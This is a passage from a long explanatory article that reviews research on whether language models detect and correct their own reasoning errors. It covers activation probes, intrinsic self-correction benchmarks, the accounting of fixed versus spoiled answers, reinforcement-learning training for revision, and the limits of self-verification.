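The researchers tested this explanation by moving the result to where the check could use it. Qwen2.5-1.5B reads 16 as two tokens, 1 and 6. At the 1, the model predicts the next digit, which should be 3, and by layer 22 its activations contain information about that digit. The researchers added these activations to layer 1 at the 6. Accuracy on solutions with 16 in both places rose by about 81 percentage points, and the model still caught most of the errors it had caught before. Similar repairs worked well in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3-Mini but helped Llama-3.2-3B only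 modestly.

The order of the layers probably isn't the whole explanation. Probes could decode the sum fairly well from Phi-3-Mini's middle layers, which might explain why it was the best at catching matching errors. But probes also worked moderately well on the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which was the worst at catching them.

A model may get a similar benefit by writing "5 + 8 = 13" before it gives a verdict, because every token it writes goes back in at the first layer. The models Bertolazzi and colleagues tested had to answer immediately, so the results don't show that they would miss the error if they could write out their working. The experiments also covered only single-digit addition in models with fewer than 4 billion parameters. The method for finding circuits approximates activation patching and can miss components, but this doesn't affect the scores in the table, which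 come directly from the models' verdicts.

Even a model that recomputed every sum would miss many conceptual errors, such as adding 34 and 27 in the hall problem.

### Reading correctness from activations

Other researchers have tried to tell from a model's activations whether its answer is right. Sun and colleagues found that probes on Gemma 2 2B could predict the first digit of a correct sum, and they built error detectors from pairs of such probes. One probe predicts the digit the model is about to write and the other predicts the correct digit. If the two differ, the detector flags an error. Most of the detectors they tried were over 90% accurate on a set where half of the model's answers were wrong. Detectors trained on bare sums were about 85% accurate on the additions in GSM8K solutions.

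They then used a detector to help the model correct itself. The detector flagged 200 of 685 steps, 178 of which were wrong. After each flagged step, the software added a message such as "That step looks suspicious" and had the model redo the sum. Even though the detector had found the errors for it, this small model corrected only 21 of the 178 (11.8%) with the best messages. It kept all 22 correct steps that the detector had flagged by mistake.

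Reasoning models offer more to probe because they often reach an answer, write "wait" and try again. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether each of these intermediate answers was correct. They tested QwQ-32B and five Llama and Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

The probes were evaluated by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. For the 8B Llama model, AUROC was 0.84 on MATH but only 0.67 on logic problems. A probe trained on GSM8K did almost as well on MATH, at 0.80, but reached only 0.56 on the logic problems, so it hadn't learned a general signal of correctness.

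Zhang and colleagues also stopped the 8B model's reasoning once the probe's confidence in an intermediate answer passed a threshold. One threshold reduced token use on MATH by 24%, and accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 88.2%. A stricter threshold reduced token use by 19% with no loss of accuracy. They conclude that the models encode whether an answer is correct but don't fully use this information. However, the probe has an advantage over the model because it was trained on thousands of answers already labelled right or wrong.

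### Correct answers or easy problems?

A probe can get a high AUROC by detecting which problems are hard, without detecting any mistakes. Suppose a model gets an easy problem right in nine of ten attempts and a hard problem right in one of ten. A probe that gives every attempt at the easy problem a high score and every attempt at the hard one a low score will rank most correct attempts above most incorrect ones.

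Pairing each of the 10 right attempts with each of the 10 wrong ones gives 100 pairs. The right attempt scores higher in 81 pairs, the two tie in 18, and the wrong attempt scores higher in one. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.90, even though the probe can't tell a right attempt from a wrong one at the same problem.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, expresses this as

AUROC = λ × AUROC within problems + (1 − λ) × AUROC between problems

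where λ is the share of pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. In the example, λ is 0.18 and the AUROC within problems is 0.5. Many studies collect only one attempt per problem, so λ is zero and the score can't show whether the probe knows anything about the attempt itself.

On 192,000 responses from DeepSeek-R1, Bulut found that a measure of problem difficulty scored 0.873 at predicting success without using any information from the attempt being judged. Bulut also reconstructed a published probe that predicts success from the first few tokens of a response. At the fourth token, it scored 0.849 when comparing responses across problems but 0.496, no better than chance, when comparing responses to the same problem. This is strong evidence against interpreting the early signal as knowledge that a mistake is coming. Bulut leaves open whether probes at intermediate answers, like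 Zhang and colleagues', do better. They might, because by then the model has an answer to assess.

The same issue affects the strongest claims about hidden knowledge of errors. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.95 for a probe on Qwen2.5-3B. The model rated its own confidence at an average of 4.55 out of 5 for its wrong solutions and 4.87 for its right ones. The paper concludes that models detect their errors internally while expressing confidence in the wrong solutions.

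Among attempts at the same problem, the wrong ones got higher error scores on average for several models. But the difference was small for Qwen2.5-14B, and for a 7B reasoning model the right attempts scored slightly higher, though only 14 problems had both right and wrong attempts. The probe was also poor at choosing among attempts. When Qwen2.5-3B tried each problem 12 times, picking the attempt with the lowest error score gave 62% accuracy, against 56% for a random pick and 75% for a majority vote. At least one attempt was right on 88% of the problems. A probe that detected errors 95% of the time should have done much better, so much of this probe's score probably came from recognizing hard problems.

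The text of a response can also reveal a lot about reasoning failures. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe on two Qwen3 reasoning models with a classifier that used only eleven features of the written text, such as how often the model backtracked. The probe scored 0.81 for both models, while the classifier scored 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B one, so the activations added a little beyond the text features.

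Subhnil and colleagues also had the model continue from many points in its reasoning to find the step after which it almost never reached the right answer. No single probe located this step better than a simple rule that guesses a late step from the length of the reasoning. A signal that helps detect a wrong answer may therefore be of little help in locating the error.

For factual questions, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that activations improved predictions of correctness over prompt features by at most about 3 percentage points. It gives a good reason to expect such a small gain: whether an answer is correct depends on the world as well as on the model, so the model need not represent it.

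### Information that is present and information that is used

Some tasks show more clearly that a model has the right value but outputs another. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave small models a prompt that set KEY1 to "apple" and later set KEY2 to "banana", with long stretches of filler text in between. The models then had to give the value of KEY1. When Qwen2.5-3B picked the wrong word, a probe on its last layer could still identify the right one 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance.

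Karim and colleagues measure this gap using mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If V is the correct value, H the model's activations and Y its output, then

share of information used = I(V; Y) / I(V; H)

Identifying one of 50 equally likely words takes log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. By a standard bound, a probe with 74% accuracy must have at least 3.3 of those bits. The same bound guarantees only 0.03 bits for an output that is always wrong. The task requires copying a word rather than calculating, but the result shows that useful information can reach the last layer without determining the output.

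Restating the correct value every 128 tokens, which put it closer to the question, nearly eliminated the problem. With 1,024 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B went from 0 to 399 right answers out of 400. In the apple problem, the model also had the information it needed, but it computed the sum too late for the check.

Making a model use a signal of its own errors is harder. When Yuan and colleagues shifted the activations along the direction their probe had found, accuracy rose by at most 4 percentage points. Asking the model to revise only its wrong answers raised it by one point. They also mixed activations from right attempts into new ones, and in one setting Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell to zero. They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". The last test is weak evidence for this, because an intervention that makes the output incoherent damages much else besides the error signal.

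Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, found a direction that affects whether models catch errors. They inserted mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of four open reasoning models. In the three trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, 55% to 78% of the GSM8K responses reached a wrong conclusion in the reasoning but gave the right final answer, without mentioning the mistake. In one case, the reasoning ended with $20, but the final answer was $18, which was correct.

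The models might have solved the problem again when they wrote the answer. Phan and colleagues tested this by hiding the question, and the pattern persisted, although the reasoning could still have contained much of the question's information.

Subtracting the average activations during ordinary correct answers from the average during these recovered answers gives a "critique vector". Adding this vector to Qwen3-4B's activations raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K problems with inserted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, while subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%. In another test, R1-32B had accepted 7 + 2 + 20 = 30, but with the vector added it recalculated and got 29.

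The words most closely associated with the vector include "Wait", "However" and "Nope". This suggests that the vector makes the model more likely to object, without necessarily helping it identify the wrong step. Tsui's steering direction similarly made Llama-3.1-8B correct more errors that appeared in its own turn. A model that objects more readily can also reject correct work, and adding the vector made Qwen3-4B somewhat worse at recognizing solutions without errors.

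The silent corrections were also much rarer when nobody inserted a mistake. On ordinary GSM8K problems, R1-8B's reasoning reached a wrong conclusion 17.5% of the time, and the final answer was right in only about one in nine of those cases.

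## Self-correction without new information

Suppose the model that answered 849 in the hall problem gets one more message: "Review your answer and correct any mistakes." The user could send the same message after the right answer, 859, so the message gives the model a reason to look again but no evidence of a mistake.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls this setting intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its answer using only its own abilities. The model may write a critique first, but it gets no outside feedback, such as a user's objection, a search result, a failed software test or another model's verdict.

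### How the right answer leaked in

Two methods from 2023, RCI and Reflexion, had models criticize and revise their own answers, but used the correct answers to decide when to stop. The model had to try again only when its answer was wrong, so the large apparent gains relied on information that the model didn't have on its own.

Huang and colleagues repeated this with up to two rounds of revision. GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K, and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The model revises only wrong answers, so it can't spoil a right one, and it can infer from being asked again that its last answer was wrong. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so after a wrong answer, a model that tried two of the remaining four at random would find the right one half the time. Random guessing alone would therefore raise GPT-3.5's score from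 75.8% to about 88%.

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) estimates how much five newer models gain from being told only whether their answers were right or wrong before revising them. Compared with ordinary self-reflection, accuracy was 1.1 points higher for DeepSeek-R1 and 7.4 points higher for GPT-4o.

### What happened without the leak

Huang and colleagues then removed the correct answers from the procedure. Each model answered a question, then reviewed its answer and answered again for up to two rounds. They tested GPT-3.5 on the full question sets and the other models on 200 questions from each.

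| Model | Questions | First answer | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonsenseQA | 84.0% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama-2-70B | GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |
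| Llama-2-70B | CommonsenseQA | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% |

Revision lowered accuracy every time. Rewording the review request reduced the loss in some cases, but no wording raised accuracy above the first score. With the best wording, GPT-4-Turbo scored 91.0% on GSM8K, one fewer correct answer than on its first attempt. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

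Huang and colleagues also found two other ways in which earlier studies had overstated the benefit. Revision gives a model extra attempts, so it should be compared with a simpler method that uses the same number. When copies of GPT-3.5 debated GSM8K problems and produced nine responses, they got 83.0% right, while a majority vote among nine independent responses got 88.2%. In another study, the model had to write text containing certain words, and the review request gave more complete instructions than the original prompt. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the original prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8%, and revision lowered this to 75.1%.

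These models are all long out of date, and the experiments didn't separate conceptual errors from computational ones.

### The break-even condition

A fall in accuracy doesn't mean that a model fixed few of its mistakes. With accuracy *a* before revision, fixed rate *f* and spoiled rate *s*, revision adds (1 − a)f to the accuracy and takes away a × s. The break-even condition is therefore the same as for a user's objections, and accuracy rises only if

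f / s > a / (1 − a)

| Accuracy before revision | f must be more than | Revision can't help if s is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 × s | 100% |
| 80% | 4 × s | 25% |
| 90% | 9 × s | 11% |
| 95% | 19 × s | 5.3% |

The last column assumes that the model fixes every wrong answer. Even then, a model that starts at 95% accuracy would gain nothing if it also changed one in 19 of its right answers to wrong ones.

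Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, applied this accounting to GPT-4's GSM8K results. GPT-4 started with 191 right answers out of 200 and had 183 after one round of intrinsic revision. The published totals are consistent with it fixing anywhere from none to all nine of its wrong answers, and therefore spoiling between 8 and 17 right ones. When an answer key determined which answers to revise, GPT-4 went from 191 to 195, so it fixed exactly four. If it had fixed those four without the key, spoiling four of the 191 right answers would have cancelled the gain.

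### What has changed since 2023

Revision no longer generally lowers accuracy on reasoning tasks. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, on puzzles, exam questions and word games. Revision improved the models' average results on every benchmark. The gains were largest on SAT problems, which ask for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. A model can check a solution by substituting its values into the formula. On these problems, revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% without changing any correct answer to a wrong one.

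*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports more mixed results from 29 open models. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and in 10 of 28 on GSM8K.

The table applies the break-even condition to some results from both studies. HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) is a set of expert-level questions, limited here to multiple choice, and BBEH is a collection of hard reasoning tasks.

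| Model and questions | Accuracy before | f | s | f/s needed | Actual f/s | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 0.2 | 1.8 | +25.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 8.4 | 6.4 | −1.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 3.9 | 11.5 | +6.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HLE | 11.0% | 12.4% | 77.3% | 0.12 | 0.16 | +2.5 |
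| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH without answer options | 80.9% | 9.4% | 0.5% | 4.2 | 19 | +1.4 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers, and the 70B model changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones. It still lost accuracy because it had many more right answers to begin with. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed more than three-quarters of its right answers on HLE to wrong ones, and gained accuracy only because so few of its first answers were right. This looks more like answering the questions again than recognizing mistakes. Gemini rarely changed a right answer, so its small gain is better evidence that it could tell right answers from wrong ones.

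Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with a vote among several independent attempts, so the gains they report may come partly from the extra computation. They also didn't sort the errors by type.

Some apparent corrections don't involve any change in reasoning. A scoring program has to find the final answer in the model's text, so it marks a response wrong if the text breaks off too early. If the revised response is complete, the program records a correction. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, separated such cases from real changes of answer. In 12 combinations of model and task where the program often couldn't read an answer, changes in readability affected accuracy more than changes in the answers did. In a smaller test on two large models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B, accuracy rose by as much as 27.5 points, but there was no net gain on questions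 where the program could read both the original and revised answers.

The 25.5-point gain of Llama-3.1-8B warrants caution because the same model scored 81.6% on GSM8K without revision in another study. Its initial 17.4% in Zhang's test probably reflects a restrictive first prompt or a scoring problem more than its ability.

### CorrectBench

That other study, *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), introduced a benchmark called CorrectBench. It compared 11 correction methods, some of them intrinsic, on about 100 questions from each of seven datasets.

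The intrinsic methods had very different effects. Self-Refine, in which a model criticizes its answer and rewrites it, raised average accuracy on MATH from 75.1% to 81.8%, and on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA from 18.6% to 40.7%. GPQA questions normally have four options, so the starting score is below what guessing would give. Some of the gain may therefore have come from repairing badly formed answers. On GSM8K, Self-Refine reached 91.7%, about the same as the 92.0% reached by asking for a chain of thought. Reflexion without its external tools lowered GSM8K accuracy by 18.8 points.

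Tie and colleagues also measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed wrong answers and spoiled right ones when using Chain-of-Verification, in which a model writes questions to check its draft and answers them. They concluded that the method corrects errors effectively and rarely spoils right answers. The results look less favorable when these rates are combined with Claude's accuracy before revision.

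| Questions | Accuracy before | f | s | f/s needed | Actual f/s | Expected change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 32.3% | 31.6% | 8.1% | 0.5 | 3.9 | +18.8 |
| AQUA (algebra) | 81.3% | 36.0% | 8.0% | 4.3 | 4.5 | +0.2 |
| HotpotQA (general knowledge) | 88.3% | 52.1% | 6.7% | 7.5 | 7.8 | +0.2 |

On HotpotQA, Claude fixed more than half of the wrong answers, but given its starting accuracy, this would barely have changed the total number of correct answers. This estimate is approximate because the answers used to measure the rates seem to have come from several models.

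CorrectBench gives only indirect evidence about types of error. Tie and colleagues classified the cases where correction failed on GPQA and MATH. Only 3.5% were computational errors, while 32.9% were logical oversights, such as a misapplied formula, and 10.8% were misunderstandings of the question. Without labels for the errors before revision, we can't tell whether revision removed most computational errors or there were few to begin with. *CyberCorrect* (2026) criticizes existing correction methods for treating arithmetic and other errors alike.

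### The accuracy-correction paradox

In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) tried to connect the type of error with the chance of fixing it. Three older models solved 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems and then reviewed their incorrect solutions. The strongest model fixed the smallest share of its errors, which Li calls the accuracy-correction paradox.

| Model | Accuracy | Errors | Fixed | 95% confidence interval | Spoiled rate that would cancel the gain |
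|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 5 (16.7%) | 6% to 35% | 1.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 45 (26.8%) | 20% to 34% | 13.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 43 (29.1%) | 22% to 37% | 12.2% |

DeepSeek made only 30 errors, and its confidence interval contains almost all of the other two models' intervals, so there may be no paradox to explain. Li also tested only wrong answers, so we don't know how often each model spoils right answers when reviewing them. The last column shows how much this would matter. If reviewing spoiled 5% of right answers, it would raise accuracy for GPT-3.5 and Claude but lower it for DeepSeek.

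Li's explanation is that stronger models make "deeper" errors. Calculation errors were 62% of GPT-3.5's errors, 37% of Claude's and 22% of DeepSeek's. The rest were errors of logic or of setting up the problem, most of which would be conceptual. A second attempt plausibly fixes a slip more easily than a wrong method. But the models labelled their own errors, and Claude recognized only 10.1% of its wrong solutions as wrong. DeepSeek's 22% also can't be a share of 30 errors, since six would be 20% and seven would be 23%. Claude fixed slightly more of its errors than GPT-3.5, though a smaller share of them were calculation errors. Testing the explanation would require knowing how often the models fixed each type of error, which Li doesn't report.

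Claude fixed nearly three times as many errors as it recognized when asked to judge its solutions. It may have solved many of the problems again without finding what was wrong with its earlier solutions.

### What reasoning models do after their first answer

Reasoning models often review their work without being asked. A model might reach 849 in the hall problem, write "Wait", redo the multiplication and end with 859. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined how often such reviews change the answer. They collected 3,427 responses to mathematical problems from each of eight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1-0528, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-8B. They used another model to mark each point where a response reached a possible final answer, and treated the text between two such answers as a reflection.

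Over 90% of the reflections ended with the same answer or another correct form of it, and for most models, under 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first answer used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

These percentages understate the models' ability to correct themselves, because reflection can't improve a first answer that is already right. In another experiment, Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B as soon as a detector found its first answer. Average accuracy was 80.9%, compared with 84.7% when the model continued. Continuing therefore fixed a net fifth of the about 19% of answers that were wrong at the stopping point, although the detector may sometimes have stopped the model too early.

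The study doesn't separate conceptual from computational errors, and it misses every correction a model makes before its first answer. If a model writes 34 × 27 = 908 and changes it to 918 before subtracting 59, the correction doesn't count as a reflection. Reasoning models may fix many of their computational errors this way.

### Training a model to correct itself

An obvious way to teach self-correction is to fine-tune a model on examples of it. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. The last two columns of the table show shares of all problems.

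| Training examples | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| The model's own successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus right answers followed by right answers | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus right answers followed by right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

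Training only on successful corrections taught the model to change its answers, including the right ones. Adding examples of right answers that stayed right made it more cautious, and in the last row the second attempt did not change any result. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) also found that changing the prompts produced a trade-off between keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones. Kumar and colleagues also point out that fine-tuning changes the mistakes a model makes. The model got better at correcting the old mistakes in its training examples but worse at correcting its new ones.

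Their alternative, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning on the model's current attempts. The first stage rewards a correct second attempt while keeping the first attempt close to the original model's. This prevents the model from just improving its first answer and repeating it. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus when the second improves on the first.

After this training, revision raised accuracy by 4.4 points instead of lowering it by 11.2, mostly because the model changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of all problems on which it did so fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share of wrong answers it fixed rose from about 10% to 14.5%.

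Kumar and colleagues show one corrected computational error and one corrected conceptual error, but don't count how many of each kind the model corrected. In the first example, the model calculated that 192 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7, then got the correct remainder, 3, on its second attempt. In the other, it misunderstood how a function behaves and concluded that the function takes infinitely many values, then corrected this to three.

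*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made a different kind of training well known. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. R1-Zero began to stop and reconsider its reasoning during training, even though revision was not rewarded directly. Its developers called this an "aha moment".

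*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trains a model directly to check its own work. The model alternates between solving problems and judging its recent solutions, with a separate reward for each task. *BiVerify* (2026) instead makes the revision procedure more careful. It reports that 288 wrong answers became right at some point during repeated revision, and 261 of these (90.6%) were right at the end. This is an encouraging sign that later rounds needn't undo earlier corrections, but whether revision breaks even also depends on how many right answers became wrong.

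The strongest result in Stav and colleagues' tests came from Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a model that already reasons before its first answer. Its accuracy on the SAT problems rose from 97% to 100%, so it fixed every wrong answer without changing any correct ones to wrong. These problems are unusually easy to check, however, and the model had only a few errors to fix.

### Does reinforcement learning create self-correction?

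According to its developers, R1-Zero's tendency to reconsider its work emerged during reinforcement learning. *SRPO* (2025) reports a similar pattern in another model, which did little checking early in training but clearly backtracked later. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation. It divides self-correction into producing an answer and deciding whether to keep it, and argues that reinforcement learning improves the decision in a way that imitating examples does not.

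Other researchers found self-reflection in models before any reinforcement learning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero was trained from, on 500 MATH questions and found that it already wrote words such as "wait" and "aha". R1-Zero wrote them more often, but responses containing them weren't necessarily more accurate. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) gave models misleading reasoning at different points in pre-training and found that some could already recover from it. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found self-reflection in a small pre-trained Qwen model, though far less often than in a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

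Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced where language models get the word "wait". They examined 18 models that developers had trained by reinforcement learning from base models that hardly ever used the word. Training raised accuracy on 500 MATH problems by a median of 42.9 points, but 17 of the 18 models still almost never wrote "wait". One model's accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, yet it used the word only four times in about 2.4 million tokens. By contrast, 13 of 14 models adopted the word after fine-tuning on the reasoning of other models. OLMo-3, an open model whose developers released its intermediate versions, began using it late in pre-training, when the data began to include examples of reasoning. Reinforcement learning then more than doubled how often the model used it.

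This is strong evidence that the word "wait" usually comes from training data, but a model can also correct a mistake without writing it. Kou and colleagues therefore also inserted arithmetic errors into correct solutions and counted how often a model wrote "wait", "hmm" or something similar soon afterward. Reinforcement learning made OLMo-3 better at telling the faulty solutions from the correct ones, but also more likely to write such words when there was no error.

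When reinforcement learning rewards only the final answer, most of the measured benefit has come from better first attempts. In Kang and colleagues' study, it raised the accuracy of a 7B model's first answers by 7.7 points but the gain from later reflections by only 0.1. For a 32B model, the figures were 4.6 and 0.3. Both models had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so they may have had less left to learn about reflection. SCoRe, which rewards the second attempt directly, improved the effect of revision by 15.6 points, so reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's judgement of when to revise. The base model in that experiment could already fix about one in ten of its wrong answers, so the training strengthened an existing ability.

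## Whether checking is easier than solving

Revision only helps if a model can tell its wrong answers from its right ones. A well-known argument says that models should be good at this:

1. Many problems are easier to check than to solve.
2. A model that can sometimes solve a problem should therefore be even better at checking answers to it.
3. So the model can produce several answers, check each one and keep one that passes.

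The argument also depends on the checker catching the particular mistakes the solver makes, a premise people often leave out. If a solver is right 95% of the time, a checker that approves every answer is also right 95% of the time, but it catches none of the mistakes.

Checking a solution is easier than finding one for many puzzles. In graph coloring, the solver gives each point in a network one of a few colors so that no two connected points match. Finding a coloring can take a long search, but checking one only requires looking at each connection. Checking isn't easier for every problem, though. Someone who doesn't know who wrote a book can't check a proposed name from memory either.

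### GPT-4 as its own checker

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested the second premise on GPT-4, which is now long out of date. They chose tasks whose answers a simple program can check, including graph coloring and the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. They also used Blocksworld, where the model plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld, which disguises the same kind of problem with unfamiliar words.

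GPT-4 proposed an answer, then judged it in a separate query. If it rejected the answer, the researchers added its criticism to the next prompt, for up to 15 rounds. They then replaced GPT-4 as the judge with a program that is always right. In a further test, they gave GPT-4 no feedback and repeated the original question until the program accepted an answer or GPT-4 had tried 15 times. Each task had 100 problems.

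| Task | Single answer | GPT-4 judges | Program judges and reports the first error | Program judges, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph coloring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% |

Having GPT-4 check its own answers lowered accuracy on three tasks and raised it on Blocksworld. One of the drops was only two problems and another only four, so graph coloring is the only task where self-checking clearly hurt.

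The researchers also separately tested how well GPT-4 could judge colorings. It accepted only 5 of 118 correct colorings (4%), often rejecting the others because of connections that didn't exist. It accepted 7% of the wrong ones, so its approval was no evidence that a coloring was correct. Its verdicts were right 72.4% of the time, less than the 76.4% it would have scored by rejecting every coloring.

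A check that takes a few lines of code can therefore be hard for a model. Stechly and colleagues argue that the computational difficulty of a task should hardly matter to a model that mostly retrieves approximate matches from its training. The graph coloring result fits this view better than the Blocksworld result. Newer models can do much better on problems that are easy to check, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did when it revised its answers to SAT problems.

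The last column of the table shows that, except on Blocksworld, most or all of GPT-4's improvement came from repeated attempts with a reliable judge rather than from the criticism.

### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, proposed a measure of how much a model can gain from checking. The generation-verification gap is the rise in accuracy when a verifier's scores determine which answers to keep. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, use a simple version for a verifier that accepts or rejects each answer:

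gap = accuracy of the accepted answers − accuracy of all answers

If *a* is the share of answers that are right, *t* the share of right answers the verifier accepts and *m* the share of wrong answers it accepts, then

gap = at / (at + (1 − a)m) − a

Suppose a solver gets 80 of 100 answers right, and the verifier accepts 95% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. It accepts 76 right answers and 2 wrong ones, so 97.4% of the accepted answers are right, a gap of 17.4 points over the solver's 80%. The gap is positive whenever the verifier accepts a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. This measure doesn't penalize a verifier for rejecting right answers, because it assumes the solver can keep trying until the verifier accepts something.

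*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines the gap more broadly, as the difference between a model's accuracy when it selects from several answers and its accuracy when it gives only one. Under that definition, a majority vote can produce a positive gap even if no answer is checked.

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question from models that had only been pre-trained. In nearly every mathematics test, the smallest models, such as Qwen1.5-0.5B, gained nothing from checking their own answers. On factual questions, even Qwen2-72B gained less than one point. Sudoku is easy to check in principle, but a model benefits only if it can carry out the check. On small puzzles, checking raised Qwen2-72B's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%, while the Qwen2 models with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained essentially nothing.

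Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. Verification helped more with mathematics and logic puzzles than with questions that depend on knowledge. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from verifiers in a different model family. More accurate models were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

This may be partly because the better models had already checked their work, so the remaining errors were ones they had failed to catch. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' answers and 73% of the DeepSeek models', compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

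### Why the kind of error matters

A different calculation can expose a slip. If a model has written 34 × 27 = 908, dividing 908 by 27 gives about 33.6 instead of 34, which reveals the error. The model that added 34 and 27 to get 61 could check its work the same way, by subtracting 27 from 61. The check would pass because the addition is correct, even though it answers the wrong question. A checker that shares the misconception will approve the method however carefully it calculates.

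The same thing can happen with an overlooked condition. In the egg problem, a checker that also overlooks the minimum of 200 will find nothing wrong with 157.

Shared errors can greatly reduce the value of checking. Suppose a solver gets 20 of 100 problems wrong and a checker misses 10% of errors, so two wrong answers go undetected. If 10 of the 20 errors come from a misconception the checker shares, and it misses all of those but still only 10% of the rest, 11 wrong answers go undetected.

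In general, if *e* is the solver's error rate, *c* the share of errors that the checker always misses because it shares them, and *m* the share of the remaining errors that it misses, then

undetected errors = e × (c + (1 − c)m)

More checks of the same kind hardly help. The table shows how many of the 100 answers would be wrong but undetected, assuming that a single check is enough to reject an answer and that the checks miss the unshared errors independently of one another.

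| Errors the checker shares | One check | Three checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.02 |
| Half | 11 | 10.01 |

A checker can also make the same computational error as the solver. A model that always calculates 34 × 27 as 908 will approve 908 if it just repeats the multiplication. But dividing 908 by 27 is a simple way to catch that error, while catching a misconception requires a better understanding of the problem. Gull and colleagues' judges likewise caught far more of the planted arithmetic errors than of the misstated rules.

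### How often errors agree

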